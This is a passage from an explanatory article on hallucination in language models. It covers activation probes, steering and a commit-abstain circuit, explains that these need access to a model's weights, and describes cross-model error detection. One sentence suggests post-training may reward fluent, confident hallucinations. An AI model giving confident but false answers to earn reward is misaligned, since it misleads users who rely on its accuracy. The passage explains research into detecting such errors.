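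The method combines the two explanations of hallucination by changing what training rewards, using activations to decide. Goodfire also points to incentives to explain why models don't already use the information the probes find. Facts are so hard to check during training that ordinary post-training may reward fluent, confident hallucinations.

### Who can use these methods

Reading or changing a model's activations requires access to its weights. Companies can do this with their own models, and anyone with enough computing power can do it with open ones such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Someone who uses ChatGPT through a website can't attach a probe to it or steer it. The policy built on the commit-abstain circuit also requires access to the weights.

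Detection offers a partial way around this. A probe on one model can find errors in another model's text, so an outsider could feed a closed chatbot's answer to an open model and run the probe there. Obeso and colleagues tested this only among open models, and found that larger models' errors were harder to detect. The outsider would also have to pay to run a second model, while a company that attaches a linear probe to its own chatbot uses activations the chatbot has already computed.
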